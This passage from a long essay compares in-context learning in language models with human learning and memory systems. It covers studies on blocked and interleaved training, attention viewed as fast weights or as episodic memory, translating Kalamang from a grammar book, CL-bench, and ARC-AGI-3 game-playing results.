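Language models learn from text that people wrote, so they could show the outward signs of human learning without learning as people do. Russin and colleagues suspect that the blocking advantage in Llama 2 comes from human writing, which tends to put related examples next to each other. If people write in that order because it suits human learners, a model trained on their text would do better with prompts ordered the same way, however it works internally. The Markov chains only partly avoid this problem. The models could not have remembered the answers, but they had still learned from human text how to use a context.

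Russin and colleagues' own small networks never saw human text, but the researchers chose the training tasks to produce the blocking advantage. Neither the objection about human text nor the one about chosen tasks applies to their result on flexibility and retention, or to the work by Pesnot Lerousseau and Summerfield. The transformers in that work saw only lists of random numbers in place of pictures and digits, and the researchers varied the amount of repetition over a wide range instead of picking a setting that gave a human-like result.

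The researchers also looked for a shared mechanism. In one experiment they trained 20 people without repetition and 20 with a lot of it, then blurred the ring of pictures and let participants uncover a small area at a time with the mouse. People trained without repetition usually found the matching picture and then moved to the digit three steps on. The transformer used an induction head, which searched for the digit that an earlier layer had linked to the middle picture. Both methods involve a search and a three-step link, but the network links all seven pairs at once before it searches, while people search first and then follow a single link. The task leaves few other ways to apply the rule, so the similarity is weak evidence of a common mechanism, and the researchers warn against inferring one.

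### Where the resemblance breaks down

People and transformers differ most clearly in how the order of training affects them. Pesnot Lerousseau and Summerfield gave 50 people varied pictures first and repetitive ones afterwards, and gave another 50 the reverse. Those who started with varied pictures were better at applying the rule to new pictures and just as good at recalling old ones. Neither order helped transformers. They learned whichever method suited the first half of training and lost it during the second, even when the second half consisted almost entirely of one picture and its digit.

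Training larger models on material in a well-chosen order can help. In *Beyond Random Sampling* (2025), a language model trained on text that repeatedly went from easier to harder matched the best result of random ordering in 41.7 per cent fewer steps. This worked when the researchers measured difficulty by how well the text compressed, but most of their other measures made no difference. In *Can Large Language Models Generalize Procedures Across Representations?* (2026), a model was trained to carry out procedures written as graphs and then the same kind of procedures written in ordinary language. It reached 78 per cent accuracy on the ordinary-language problems, compared with 38 per cent when the two kinds were mixed in training. So in-weight learning doesn't always need interleaving. However, the test covered only the ordinary-language problems, which came last, so it would not have detected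 whether the model had forgotten the graph procedures.

People learn rotated categories better from interleaved examples than from blocked ones, but learning in context does not show this advantage. The meta-trained network with frozen weights scored slightly higher with blocked examples, and order made almost no difference to Llama 2 on the rotated grid.

Forgetting in context also differs from human forgetting. After spaced practice on the harder chains, LLaMA3 scored 0.78 immediately and 0.79 after 600 steps of distraction, whereas a person's memory would have faded. Language models do forget gradually when they learn by changing their weights. *Recognition, recall, and retention of few-shot memories in large language models* (2023) found that their recall in this case declined along curves much like those for human long-term memory.

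In-context learning accounts for people's quick use of rules and the benefit of blocked training, while in-weight learning accounts for the benefit of interleaving and for slow forgetting. Russin and colleagues reproduced the benefits of both blocking and interleaving only when they let the network learn in both ways at once. A person in a psychology experiment can also learn in both ways, so a human lifetime is more like a model that keeps updating its weights as it processes text than like a single session with frozen weights.

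## Is a context window more like working memory or like changed synapses?

The distinction between a language model's activations and its weights resembles the distinction between the firing of neurons and the strength of their synapses. The distinction is less clear in the brain, because synapses change at very different speeds and some of the changes fade in under a second.

### Human memory systems

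Working memory holds what a person has in mind at the moment, such as a phone number while dialling it. Neuroscientists traditionally attribute it to neurons that keep firing after the number is out of sight. Neural activity can also briefly strengthen or weaken synapses. Episodic memory stores particular events, often after a single experience, and depends on the hippocampus, deep inside the brain. General knowledge and skills depend on slower changes in the neocortex, the brain's outer layer. Many memories that at first need the hippocampus come to depend more on the neocortex over weeks to years, a process called consolidation.

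| Memory | Rough capacity | Typical duration | What usually ends it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working memory | About four unrelated items | Seconds, unless rehearsed | Distraction |
| Short-term synaptic change | No good estimate | Under a second to minutes | Natural decay |
| Episodic memory | Thousands of events or more | Days to decades | Failure to find the memory |
| Slow neocortical change | A language and much else | Years to decades | Gradual forgetting, disease |
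| A model's context | Often 128,000 tokens, up to a million or more | Unchanged for the whole session | The end of the session, or the length limit |

Gershman, Fiete and Irie (2025), in *Key-value memory in the brain*, cite estimates of the whole human brain's capacity that range from 10⁷ to 10¹⁵ bits. Human working memory may also rely partly on changed synapses. Irie and Gershman (2025), in *Fast weight programming and linear transformers*, point out that some synapses can strengthen within seconds, which in principle is fast enough to help with working memory tasks.

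### Learning in ongoing activity

In Patel's interview *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*, Karpathy compares the KV cache to working memory because the model has direct access to everything in it. He calls the knowledge stored in the weights a "hazy recollection" of the training text. He says a model trained on a book can answer questions about it roughly correctly, but answers much better with the chapter in its context.

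Some neuroscientists think that the brain also learns through its ongoing activity, which would make working memory a way to learn as well as to store information. Wang, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2018), several of whom had worked on the lever experiment, proposed a theory of this kind in *Prefrontal cortex as a meta-reinforcement learning system*. In their theory, the chemical dopamine slowly adjusts synapses in the prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain, until the activity there can learn from rewards by itself.

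One of their simulations used a choice between two options whose chances of reward were sometimes stable and sometimes changed often. After each reward, a simple learner updates its estimate of an option's value:

new estimate = old estimate + rate × (reward − old estimate)

People use a higher learning rate when the chances keep changing, and so did the trained network, even though its weights were frozen. Its learning rates were orders of magnitude higher than the 0.00005 the researchers had used to train the weights.

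A simulation can show only that a brain could work this way. Hattori, Hedrick and colleagues (2023), in *Meta-reinforcement learning via orbitofrontal cortex*, tested whether mouse brains do. The mice licked left or right for water, and the better side changed every 60 to 80 trials. In five mice, the researchers used light to block an enzyme in the orbitofrontal cortex, a prefrontal area. Synapses there need this enzyme for lasting strengthening. Over 30 sessions, these mice learned the task more slowly than five controls. Blocking the enzyme in mice that had already mastered the task made no detectable difference, and they still tracked which side was better. But when the researchers silenced the whole area during some trials, the mice largely stopped using recent rewards to choose.

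This is the best evidence that an animal can learn within a session without lasting synaptic change in the brain area responsible for the learning. Hattori and colleagues could not rule out briefer synaptic changes, which do not need the enzyme, and other brain areas may contribute. *Meta-learning is expressed through altered prefrontal cortical dynamics* (Sun, Comrie and colleagues, 2026) reports on four rats that learned a new rule, that a feeding spot became less rewarding if they stayed near it. Early on, a reward and a missed reward pushed the rats' prefrontal activity in nearly opposite directions. Once they knew the rule, either outcome moved the activity towards the pattern associated with leaving, so slow learning had changed how the fast activity responded to rewards.

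A transformer matches these models of the prefrontal cortex less closely than it seems to, because the models are recurrent networks, which have to fit everything they remember into a fixed number of activations and renew it at every step. A transformer adds new keys and values for each token and leaves the old ones unchanged. This is why a context can hold a whole novel, while a person struggles to keep five unrelated words in mind.

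### Attention as fast synaptic change

In one kind of attention, the difference between stored activity and changed synapses disappears. Schlag, Irie and Schmidhuber (2021), in *Linear Transformers Are Secretly Fast Weight Programmers*, showed that linear attention, which omits the softmax, is formally equivalent to a design from the early 1990s. In that design, a slow network with trained weights sets temporary "fast weights" in a second network as it reads. Each token with key k and value v changes the fast weights W by

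W ← W + v kᵀ

and a query q retrieves Wq.

The doubling examples (1, 2), (2, 4) and (−1, −2) show the equivalence between linear attention and a fast-weight network. For a query of 3, linear attention uses the three stored pairs to compute 6, 24 and 6, which add up to 36. A fast-weight network stores only one number, which changes from 0 to 2, then 10, then 12 as the pairs arrive, and multiplies it by 3 to get the same 36. The same calculation can therefore be described as using a list of remembered items or a synapse that has changed strength.

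Merging items into one set of weights causes interference. Suppose a network stores the value 5 under the key (1, 0) and the value 10 under the similar key (0.6, 0.8). The fast weights become (11, 8), so the query (1, 0) returns 11 instead of 5. Standard attention stores the items separately. If it multiplies the two matching scores, 1 and 0.6, by ten before applying the softmax, the first item gets 98 per cent of the weight and the answer is about 5.1. Irie and Gershman describe a trade-off in which fast weights can process input indefinitely but retrieve imprecisely, while standard transformers retrieve precisely from a limited window.

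Irie and Gershman suggest comparing the training of slow weights to evolution and changes in fast weights to learning in the brain. In this version of the lifetime analogy, synapses change during the session. They also propose which receptors might carry fast weights in real synapses, but call this speculative. Some newer designs make fast weights decay over time, as many synaptic changes do. However, the strict equivalence covers only linear attention, and items in the KV cache of a standard transformer neither merge nor decay.

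A model can also change its slow weights during use. *Dynamic Evaluation* describes a technique in which the model takes a gradient descent step on each stretch of text it has just read. This would be a much more literal counterpart of changed synapses, but developers rarely use it because fixed weights are simpler to deploy.

### Attention as episodic memory

Episodic memory also keeps items separate. Gershman and colleagues propose that the hippocampus stores something like keys, which are used to find a memory, and that the neocortex stores the values, which are the memory's content. Recall would then work like attention, where a cue activates the best-matching keys and retrieves a weighted mixture of their values.

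Part of their evidence comes from rats that received a shock in one box. A day later, they froze only in that box. After a week, they also froze in a different box, but a brief return to the first box restored the distinction. This reminder did not restore it in rats with a damaged hippocampus, as one would expect if the hippocampus stores the keys.

On this theory, people forget mainly because they can't find a memory among similar ones. In one series of experiments, people saw several word lists and had to recall the second-to-last one. Their recall depended on the length of that list and not on the length of the list after it, so the later words had apparently not pushed the earlier ones out.

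The mathematical likeness to attention is real but very general. Gershman and colleagues note that any linear layer trained by gradient descent can be rewritten as a key-value memory, with its training inputs as keys and its error signals as values. A transformer's weights can therefore be written in the same form as its context. Standard attention differs in that it keeps each item separately available, whereas a weight matrix contains only the items' sum.

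Li, Benna and colleagues (2024), in *Linking In-context Learning in Transformers to Human Episodic Memory*, made a more specific comparison. In a free recall experiment, people study a list of words and then recall them in any order. After recalling one word, they tend to recall another that was near it in the list, more often a later word than an earlier one. A standard model explains this with a mental context that drifts slowly as the person studies:

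new context = ρ × old context + β × input from the current word

Here β sets how fast the context drifts, and ρ keeps its overall size constant. Recalling a word brings back its context, which resembles the contexts of neighbouring words and so cues their recall.

Li and colleagues gave language models a random sequence of tokens twice and measured which tokens their induction heads attended to during the second pass. Attention was strongest near the earlier occurrence of the current token, and it favoured the tokens after that occurrence over those before it. Across 12 models, the recall model fitted the 20 strongest induction heads with an average error of 0.11, compared with 1.0 for a bell curve with the same number of adjustable parameters. The fitted drift rates were in a similar range to those of people.

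The bias towards later tokens is weak evidence, because an induction head must find the token that came next in order to predict it. The spread to other neighbours is more informative. Li and colleagues also disabled the 10 per cent of heads that best fitted the recall model, and in most models this reduced the benefit of a longer context more than disabling random heads did. They caution that some other property of those heads may be responsible.

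### Reliability over long contexts

A transformer stores its keys and values exactly, but it can still fail to use them. *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?* (2026) tested 26 models on questions about documents. All were less accurate with 128,000 tokens of text than with 32,000, by a median of 10.4 percentage points. Many also invented answers more often when asked about things the documents never mentioned. For GLM 4.5 Air, the rate of invented answers rose from 3 to 12 per cent.

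Other tests found large differences between models. In the long programming conversations of *FronTalk* (2026), GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro performed fairly well as the context grew, while Claude 4 Sonnet did much worse in later turns. Cutting Claude's context, even to 10,000 tokens, could improve its results, so the extra text must have been hurting its performance. *Intelligence Degradation in Long-Context LLMs* (2026) reports a sudden drop past a critical length, from about 0.55 to 0.3 on a scale where 1 is a perfect score. Stronger models have come out since, so the sizes of these losses may be out of date.

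The softmax suggests one reason for such losses. Suppose that one token is relevant and its matching score is 10 points above that of every other token. Among N tokens, its share of the attention is

e¹⁰ / (e¹⁰ + N − 1)

which is 41 per cent for 32,000 tokens and 15 per cent for 128,000. Real models have many heads and can learn to make the gap larger, but more text always means more competition. This resembles the account of human forgetting by Gershman and colleagues, in which the memory survives and the search fails. It is unlike the decay of a synaptic change, and unlike working memory, where new items displace old ones.

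### How much a model keeps from each token

Patel gives Karpathy a figure that seems to explain why models learn so much better in context than in training. The example is Llama 3, which has 70 billion parameters and trained on 15 trillion tokens. At 16 bits per parameter, the weights hold 1.12 trillion bits, or about 0.07 bits for each training token. In use, each of the model's 80 layers stores eight keys and eight values per token, and each of these is a list of 128 numbers:

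80 × 16 × 128 = 163,840 numbers

At two bytes per number, that is 320 kilobytes, or about 2.6 million bits. Patel concludes that the model takes in roughly 35 million times as much information per token in context as in training.

That ratio compares storage space, not information learned. The system computes the cache from the tokens and the fixed weights, so it could delete and recompute it. The only new information is which token came next, and a choice among 128,000 tokens carries at most log₂ 128,000, or about 17 bits. Counting those bits instead of the cache's size reduces the ratio from 35 million to about 230. Most text is also fairly predictable. If the model's uncertainty about each token were only 3 bits, the ratio would be about 40.

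The rest of the cache is the result of processing. For example, the numbers stored at the word "she" may already reflect whom it refers to, so later tokens can use that directly. Karpathy's contrast therefore holds in a weaker form. A context preserves its text exactly and in a ready-to-use form, whereas the weights can keep only a small part of their training data.

By the same arithmetic, a full context of 128,000 tokens holds at most 2.2 million bits, or about 270 kilobytes, although its cache takes up 42 gigabytes. The lowest estimate of the whole brain's capacity is higher, at 10 million bits. Working memory can hold about four words, which come to 68 bits if they are chosen from the same vocabulary.

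### Facts in the context and facts in the weights

Models also use a fact more flexibly when it is in their context than when they learned it through fine-tuning. In *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025) gave Gemini 1.5 Flash the same invented facts in one of these two ways. Some of the facts described fictional celebrities, always with the name before the description, such as "the director of a certain film". In the test, the model had to give the name that matched a description. It was almost always right when the facts were in context. After fine-tuning, it was almost always wrong, because it tended to choose names that had been the answers in other training examples.

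The gap depended on the kind of inference:

- **Reversed comparisons.** From "femp are more dangerous than glon", the model had to work out that glon are less dangerous than femp. The context had a smaller advantage here than with the celebrities.
- **Syllogisms.** If all glon are yomp and all troff are glon, then all troff are yomp. The context had a large advantage, although fine-tuning did better than chance.
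- **A web of related facts.** The researchers described 110 categories of animals and objects in made-up words. Fine-tuning allowed some reversals, perhaps because other facts pointed to the same answer, and the context was moderately better. When the model knew only which larger group a category belonged to, both methods did badly.

For the largest sets, the researchers put only an eighth of the documents in the context, because longer contexts caused interference. They also closed the gap between fine-tuning and context by having the model draw inferences from the facts in context and adding these to the fine-tuning data. Fine-tuning then often did better than context. So weights can support flexible use of a fact if the training data includes its consequences.

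These results bear on a 2021 discussion under *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI*. One commenter objected that an AI that learned English in training and French after its release would implement the two languages in completely different ways. The commenter also asked whether a fact in the AI's weights would stay there after the AI read a correction to it. Another commenter found this separation strange but plausible, and expected a later process to move new learning into the weights. This commenter noted that adults seem to learn languages differently from children, and that on one theory of sleep, the brain writes the day's experiences into its synapses at night.

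The first commenter's prediction about facts has held up. In an ordinary session, a correction leaves the old fact in the weights, where it can still influence the output. The fine-tuned Gemini Nano, for example, sometimes placed Kaitlyn in Kingston despite the prompt. Experiments by Lampinen and colleagues show that where a fact is stored also affects what a model can do with it. The parallel with sleep is only partly right, because forming a new episodic memory changes synapses in the hippocampus during the day. The mice are a better parallel for learning without lasting synaptic change, but they were applying a skill they had already mastered, which is much less than learning French.

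### The closest human counterpart

Episodic memory is the best single match for a standard transformer's context. Both store a large amount of specific material after one exposure, keep the items separate, and fail mostly at retrieval. Working memory is the better comparison for access, because a model can use anything in its context immediately, without a reminder. Short-term synaptic change describes how linear attention updates itself, but it poorly describes a standard transformer's cache, which never decays.

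A context ends differently from any of these counterparts. It stays intact until the session closes, and then all of it is gone, as if a person remembered a whole day in detail and woke up the next morning with no trace of it. Episodic memories can last for decades, and the brain gradually builds general knowledge from them through slow changes in the neocortex. An ordinary session has no equivalent of those changes, because the model's weights stay fixed.

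## What new skills can models pick up within a context window?

A single session can hold a million tokens, which gives a model room to learn a lot. The fourth claim in the lifetime analogy is that this learning can go as deep as learning in childhood. Evidence for the claim would have to show a model gaining skills that training did not supply, either from material in the context or by trial and error there, and using them where copying an example would fail. Learning new labels for familiar images falls far short of this standard. A model would meet it by reading the rules of an invented board game, practising, and then playing well from positions it had never seen.

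Researchers can rarely search a model's training text, so they usually test whether a skill is new by removing the context. If the model succeeds only with the context, the context must have supplied something, though perhaps only one missing piece of the skill. No skill is entirely new, just as a person learning a third language relies on the first two.

### What people learn quickly

Children can learn something about a word from hearing it once. Carey and Bartlett (1978), in *Acquiring a Single New Word*, had a nursery school teacher casually ask three- and four-year-olds for the "chromium" tray, which was olive green. Weeks later many of the children still knew something about the word, often only that it named a colour. Psychologists call this fast mapping. Learning a word fully takes many more encounters. In *Fast Mapping but Poor Retention by 24-Month-Old Infants*, Horst and Samuelson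 (2008) found that two-year-olds could pick out the object a new name referred to but had mostly forgotten the name five minutes later.

Adults can learn an unfamiliar game in minutes. The ARC Prize Foundation, a non-profit that designs tests of general intelligence for AI, invited 486 members of the public to play new puzzle games without instructions. According to the foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the median successful attempt took 8.1 minutes.

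### A language from a grammar book

The best-known early test used Kalamang, a language of western New Guinea with fewer than 200 speakers and almost no presence on the internet. In *A Benchmark for Learning to Translate a New Language from One Grammar Book* (2023), Tanzer, Suzgun and colleagues gave models a linguist's grammar of Kalamang, a word list and some translated sentences. They scored translations out of 100 with chrF, which measures how many short sequences of characters a translation shares with a reference translation. For translation into Kalamang, the best model scored 45.8, and a person who had studied the same materials scored 57.0. In 2024 Google reported that Gemini 1.5, which could take in the whole book at once, translated into Kalamang about as well as that person.

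Aycock, Stap and colleagues (2024), in *Can LLMs Really Learn to Translate a Low-Resource Language from One Grammar Book?*, raised several problems with these comparisons. Each test set had only 50 short, easy sentences. The person could have learned from the test sentences while translating them. In Google's evaluation, the same person, who was not fluent, also rated the model's translations and their own.

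Aycock and colleagues then separated the grammar book's explanations from its translated example sentences and word pairs. They gave each part to Gemini 1.5 Flash and scored the results with chrF++, which also accounts for word order.

| Material in the context | Length (words) | Into Kalamang | Into English |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 11.0 | 12.7 |
| Explanations only | 81,300 | 22.6 | 27.5 |
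| Word list only | 9,000 | 29.1 | 27.9 |
| Examples and word pairs | 18,300 | 30.8 | 34.7 |
| Examples with word-by-word analysis | 22,700 | 33.7 | 32.8 |
| Whole book | 99,600 | 34.4 | 34.4 |

The explanations make up about four fifths of the book, yet the model learned less from them than from a plain word list. Adding them to the analysed examples raised the score for translation into Kalamang by 0.7 points, which was not significant. Five example sentences alone scored 38.9 for translation into Kalamang, more than the whole book. Aycock and colleagues found the same pattern with Nepali and Guarani. They also fine-tuned a small translation model on the book's example sentences, and it came within 0.2 points of Gemini with the book.

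So the model had learned to translate somewhat, mostly by reusing pieces of translated sentences. That is a weak form of the skill, because a person who understands a grammar can build sentences unlike any example. The model could use some grammar when it was presented more conveniently. In one test, it had to tell a real Kalamang sentence from a version with the words out of order. A prompt that listed the language's grammatical features in a standard form, such as its word order rules, improved the model's choices by up to 8 per cent compared with giving it the whole book. The book was also poorly suited to teaching the language, since its author wrote it for linguists rather than learners.

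These results are dated. The tested models came before reasoning models, and Kalamang has become a less reliable test as discussion of it has spread online.

### Learning from unfamiliar documents

*CL-bench*, from researchers at Tencent and Fudan University, tests many kinds of learning from text. Experts wrote 500 contexts and 1,899 tasks, spending about 20 hours on each context and its tasks. Some experts invented material, such as a legal system for a fictional country or a programming language. Others altered real documents or used material too obscure for models to have learned in training. Without the contexts, the model the researchers tested solved fewer than 1 per cent of the tasks.

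One context documents the software for a fleet of delivery drones. A user wants to fly hazardous goods in gusting wind and demands a command that skips the safety checks. The documentation contains no such command. Gemini 3 Pro correctly refused to use one, but its alternative plan omitted the required airspace request and didn't specify which drone to send or where to send it. The response met two of the four criteria, so it failed the task.

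A model fails a task if it misses any criterion, so it can learn most of a document and still fail most of the tasks. The average task has 16.6 criteria. A model with a 92 per cent chance of meeting each one, independently of the others, would pass about 25 per cent of tasks, slightly more than GPT-5.1's 23.7 per cent. Real errors tend to cluster, so GPT-5.1's true rate per criterion is probably lower than 92 per cent.

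The ten models averaged only 11.8 per cent on tasks that required them to work out laws from data or reason inside a simulated environment. The researchers conclude that induction is harder for models than applying stated rules, but their more detailed results only partly support this. GPT-5.1 solved 31.1 per cent of the tasks based on experimental data, which is above its overall score, but did much worse on those based on observational records and simulations. It also scored low on invented or modified mathematics, even though the context states the rules for those tasks.

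*Agentic Context Learning with Self-Discovered Specification* (2026) traced about 17,500 requirements from *CL-bench* back to their sources. Of these, 71.6 per cent were stated explicitly in the context or the task, almost all the others followed from patterns or examples there, and only 0.4 per cent had no basis in either. Twelve methods for helping models use a context worked little better than supplying the full text. On this benchmark, models mostly overlook or misapply the information they are given. Children's learning depends much more on working out things nobody has told them.

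### Learning from rewards in context

A learner can also get its information by acting. In the lever experiment, a network with frozen weights learned which lever paid better, because training had rewarded it for learning. Laskin, Wang and colleagues (2022) used a different kind of training in *In-context Reinforcement Learning with Algorithm Distillation*. They first ran an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm on many tasks and recorded everything it did, from its first clumsy attempts to its final skill. They then trained a transformer to predict each recorded action, which means minimising

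−Σₜ log p(aₜ | hₜ, oₜ)

where aₜ is the action at step t, oₜ is what the algorithm observed, and hₜ is the history of observations, actions and rewards up to then. The history has to cover several attempts at the task. Within one attempt the algorithm's behaviour hardly changes, but across several it gets better, so the transformer can predict the later actions well only by learning how the algorithm improves.

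In one task, the transformer had to find a goal on a small grid while seeing only its own position. With its weights frozen and the goal in a new place, it searched at first, then headed for the goal more directly in later attempts. It needed fewer attempts than the algorithm it had imitated. However, the tasks in this experiment differed only in the position of the goal.

Language models did not at first explore well by themselves. *Can Large Language Models Explore In-Context?* (Krishnamurthy, Harris and colleagues, 2024) tested several models on versions of the lever problem. Only GPT-4 explored satisfactorily, and only in one set-up, where the prompt summarised past results and asked for step-by-step reasoning. In other set-ups, models often dropped the best option early and never went back to it.

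By 2025, language models were making better use of rewards. In *Reward Is Enough*, Song, Moeini and colleagues (2025) had a model attempt a task, added the attempt and a numerical score to the context, and asked it to try again. Its answers improved over many rounds on number puzzles, creative writing and simulated science experiments. In some tests the same model supplied the scores, and its answers still improved. The model can't have received new facts about the task in those cases, so at least part of the gain came from better use of abilities it already had.

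### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3 tests how well players can work out games by trial and error. Each of its 135 games shows a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours. Depending on the game, the player can press a few keys, click on a cell or undo a move. The games have no instructions and no stated goal beyond winning, and the designers left out letters, numbers and familiar symbols. Each game has at least six levels. The first is easy enough to teach the basic controls, and later ones combine rules the player has already found.

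The score depends on how many actions a player needs. If a good human player takes h actions to finish a level for the first time and the model takes a, the model's score for the level is roughly

(h/a)²

with a cap slightly above 1. A model that takes twice as many actions scores 25 per cent, and later levels count for more. The testers stop a model after about five times the human number of actions, at which point a completed level would still be worth 4 per cent. The top score at the launch in March 2026 was 0.5 per cent, so the models were failing nearly every level, not just playing slowly.

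For each game, at least two of the ten people who tried it finished every level, but a typical person would not finish all the games.

| Model | Standard set-up | Set-up that keeps the model's reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 (March 2026) | 0.5% | |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (July 2026) | 7.8% | |
| GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (November 2026) | 70.3% | 100% |
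| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | |

Faisal (2026) reports the latest scores in *ARC Prize 2026*. If GPT-6.2 Astra had finished every level with the same efficiency, its score of 70.3 per cent would mean that it took about 19 per cent more actions than the human baseline.

ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* describes 160 games from the spring in which both models scored under 0.5 per cent. The models often understood what a single action did but then formed a false idea of the game as a whole. Sometimes a model gave up a correct hypothesis or stuck with a wrong one.

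GPT-6 Astra did much better at this. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that it turned each game into a compact set of logical rules and invented its own shorthand to track what was happening. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, Marcus (2026) reproduces an example from the eighth level of one game, in which the model noted which way a central hub was pointing and how long each moving part was. The model used fewer actions than the median human tester on 96 per cent of levels.

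The action count excludes the reasoning a model does before each move, which has no length limit. The run that scored 99.9 per cent cost $18,817, or about $340 per game if it covered the 55 games in that part of the benchmark. Astra therefore learned from less experience than people did, but used a great deal of computation.

### How much of the improvement is learning during the game?

Scores may have risen this fast because models became better at learning a game while playing it, or because developers trained them on so many similar games that they had little left to learn.

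The effect of memory is the best evidence for learning during the game. According to the Chinese news report *OpenAI两项改进让GPT-5.6 Sol在AI基准ARC-AGI-3上提分188%* (凤凰网, 2026), the official test software deleted GPT-5.6 Sol's private reasoning after every move. The model still had access to its earlier actions and some short notes, but not to the plans and insights behind them. Once the text passed 175,000 characters, the software also dropped the oldest messages. OpenAI kept the reasoning and, instead of dropping old messages, used compaction, which condenses older material. On the public games, the same model's score rose from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent, and it wrote a sixth as many tokens. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) shows the model finishing all six levels of a game in which no model on the leaderboard had got past the first.

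Both runs used the same weights, so extra training on similar games can't explain the difference. The model must have been using something it had worked out earlier in the game. GPT-6 Astra's rise from 62.7 to 99.9 per cent also supports this conclusion.

These settings differ from software built for the benchmark. In The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, François Chollet, who co-founded ARC Prize, accepts general settings open to every user but rejects tools that contain knowledge of the test. Such tools can help a lot on some games without helping on others. With one from Duke University, Claude Opus 4.6 went from 0 to 97.1 per cent on a variant of one game but stayed at 0 on another.

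Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, made models work more like physicists. The model had to decide which objects and quantities in the picture mattered, write the game's rules as a program, check the program against everything it had seen, and use it to plan moves. This brought Anthropic's models to about 99 per cent on the public games and GPT-5.6 Sol to about 95 per cent, without any change to the weights. When a game scored below 80, the researchers reran it with a stronger model or setting and kept the better result. The public games are also easier than the private ones. Still, models that did badly by themselves evidently had most of the abilities they needed but lacked a good way to organise what they found out.

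The rise in scores from one model to the next is harder to interpret because the weights changed. Between July and September, the best standard score on the semi-private games rose from 7.8 to 62.7 per cent. New training could have made the models better at learning, more familiar with games of this kind, or both.

Familiarity is a serious possibility because models were probably familiar with the two earlier ARC tests, in which the solver infers a rule from a few pairs of coloured grids. In one check, the prompt gave Gemini 3 Deep Think grids of numbers without mentioning the test or its colours, yet the model's reasoning referred to green and magenta, the correct colours for those numbers. *ARC-AGI-3* describes how a developer could go further by having a model generate millions of similar puzzles, solve them, and train on the solutions.

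To make this less useful, the designers of ARC-AGI-3 kept most of the games private and made them different in kind from the public ones. They also considered two games too similar if a single program could solve both and was less than half the combined length of two separate solutions. These measures make it unlikely that a model already knew the rules of a private game, but they can't rule out training on thousands of other puzzle games. Such training might teach a model to look for keys that move things, shapes that must match and levels that build on each other.

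Even with such training, the learning in the game would still be real. Wang and colleagues' network became able to learn about new levers by training on thousands of lever problems. It is unclear how widely the learner works, and more ARC-AGI-3 scores won't settle that. Marcus, a long-standing critic of claims about language models, called Astra's ability to build models of a game impressive and said the key question is how robust it is. He also noted that outsiders know little about how the system works. R&D World reports that ARC Prize itself cautioned that the games are bounded and deterministic, unlike most of life.

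One argument in *ARC-AGI-3* already looks weaker than it did in March. The paper argues that these models' reasoning is tied to domain knowledge, so they do well only where developers have supplied both the knowledge and a way to check answers. A near-perfect score on the private games is hard to reconcile with that view unless training included many similar games, because the private games offer no vocabulary or textbook facts to recall.

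### Days of learning and years of childhood

The people who played these games were adults with decades of learning behind them, so ARC-AGI-3 compares a trained model with a trained person. It shows that a model can match an adult who has a few minutes to learn a small, closed system. Learning such a system is a much smaller task than the learning people do in childhood.

In his interview with Patel, Amodei says that a million tokens of context "can be days of human learning", since it would take him days or weeks to read that much. A million tokens of English is about 750,000 words, which takes 50 hours to read at 250 words a minute. Amodei calls in-context learning a slightly weaker and shorter-term version of learning on the job. His best example is programming, where a new employee may need six months to get to know a company's code, while a model can read the code into its context and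 start work.

The estimate measures how much a model can take in, not how much it learns, just as someone could read a million words about the violin and still be unable to play it. Patel objects that a code base is unusual because it already contains, in writing, most of what an employee would otherwise have to learn. His video editors spend months picking up his tastes and those of his audience, and he has found no comparable way to help a model improve at such work. Amodei replies that a capable enough model could study earlier interviews, past edits and public reactions, and ask questions. That might supply much of the knowledge, but only if someone has recorded it.

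A childhood is much longer than a context window, even measured by words alone. The organisers of the BabyLM Challenge, a competition to train language models on child-sized amounts of text, assume that a child meets fewer than 100 million words by about age 13. One hundred million words would fill more than 130 contexts of a million tokens, without counting anything the child sees, touches or does.

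Models compare best with children in how few examples they need. Astra usually learned a game in fewer moves than people did, and a model can use an invented word after reading one definition. The model relies on language and concepts it acquired in training, whereas a child who hears "chromium" is still learning what colour words are. Children learn a much broader range of skills at once. In the same months, a child learns to talk, climb, share and tell when an adult is joking, all from one stream of experience that nobody has sorted into tasks. *CL-bench* covers many subjects, but each of its contexts concerns only one, and experts have included everything the model needs.

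Children also choose what to find out. In *Serious Fun*, Schulz and Bonawitz (2007) showed preschool children a box with two levers. If the child and experimenter had pressed both levers together, so that it was unclear which lever did what, the children tended to keep playing with that box even when they could have a new one. If they had seen what each lever did, they preferred the new box. In ARC-AGI-3, a model has to explore and work out what counts as winning, but the prompt already sets winning as the goal.

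Recent progress is clearest in building one skill on another. In ARC-AGI-3, a player who has not understood the early levels will get stuck on the later ones, and the best models now finish every level. In *CL-bench*, about half of the tasks depend on the solutions to earlier ones. These chains of skills are short, though. A child learns to count, then to add, and years later to solve equations, and each skill becomes so familiar that using it to learn the next takes little effort. A model keeps what it learned from an early level in notes and activations, which it has to consult again at every move.

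## Is there a limit to what fixed weights can learn from context?

Steven Byrnes, who proposed the rival mapping, thinks that in-context learning is limited because the model has to consult its notes again at every step. In March 2026 he argued that neither longer contexts nor better notes can remove this limit. They help a model keep track of information, but in his view they don't give it knowledge, by which he means new ways of thinking about a subject that later learning can build on. His examples of learners that do gain such knowledge are the human brain and AlphaZero, a program that taught itself board games over a huge number of matches. He says no set of notes could give a 15-year-old what another 20 years of learning would.

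### The linear algebra thought experiment

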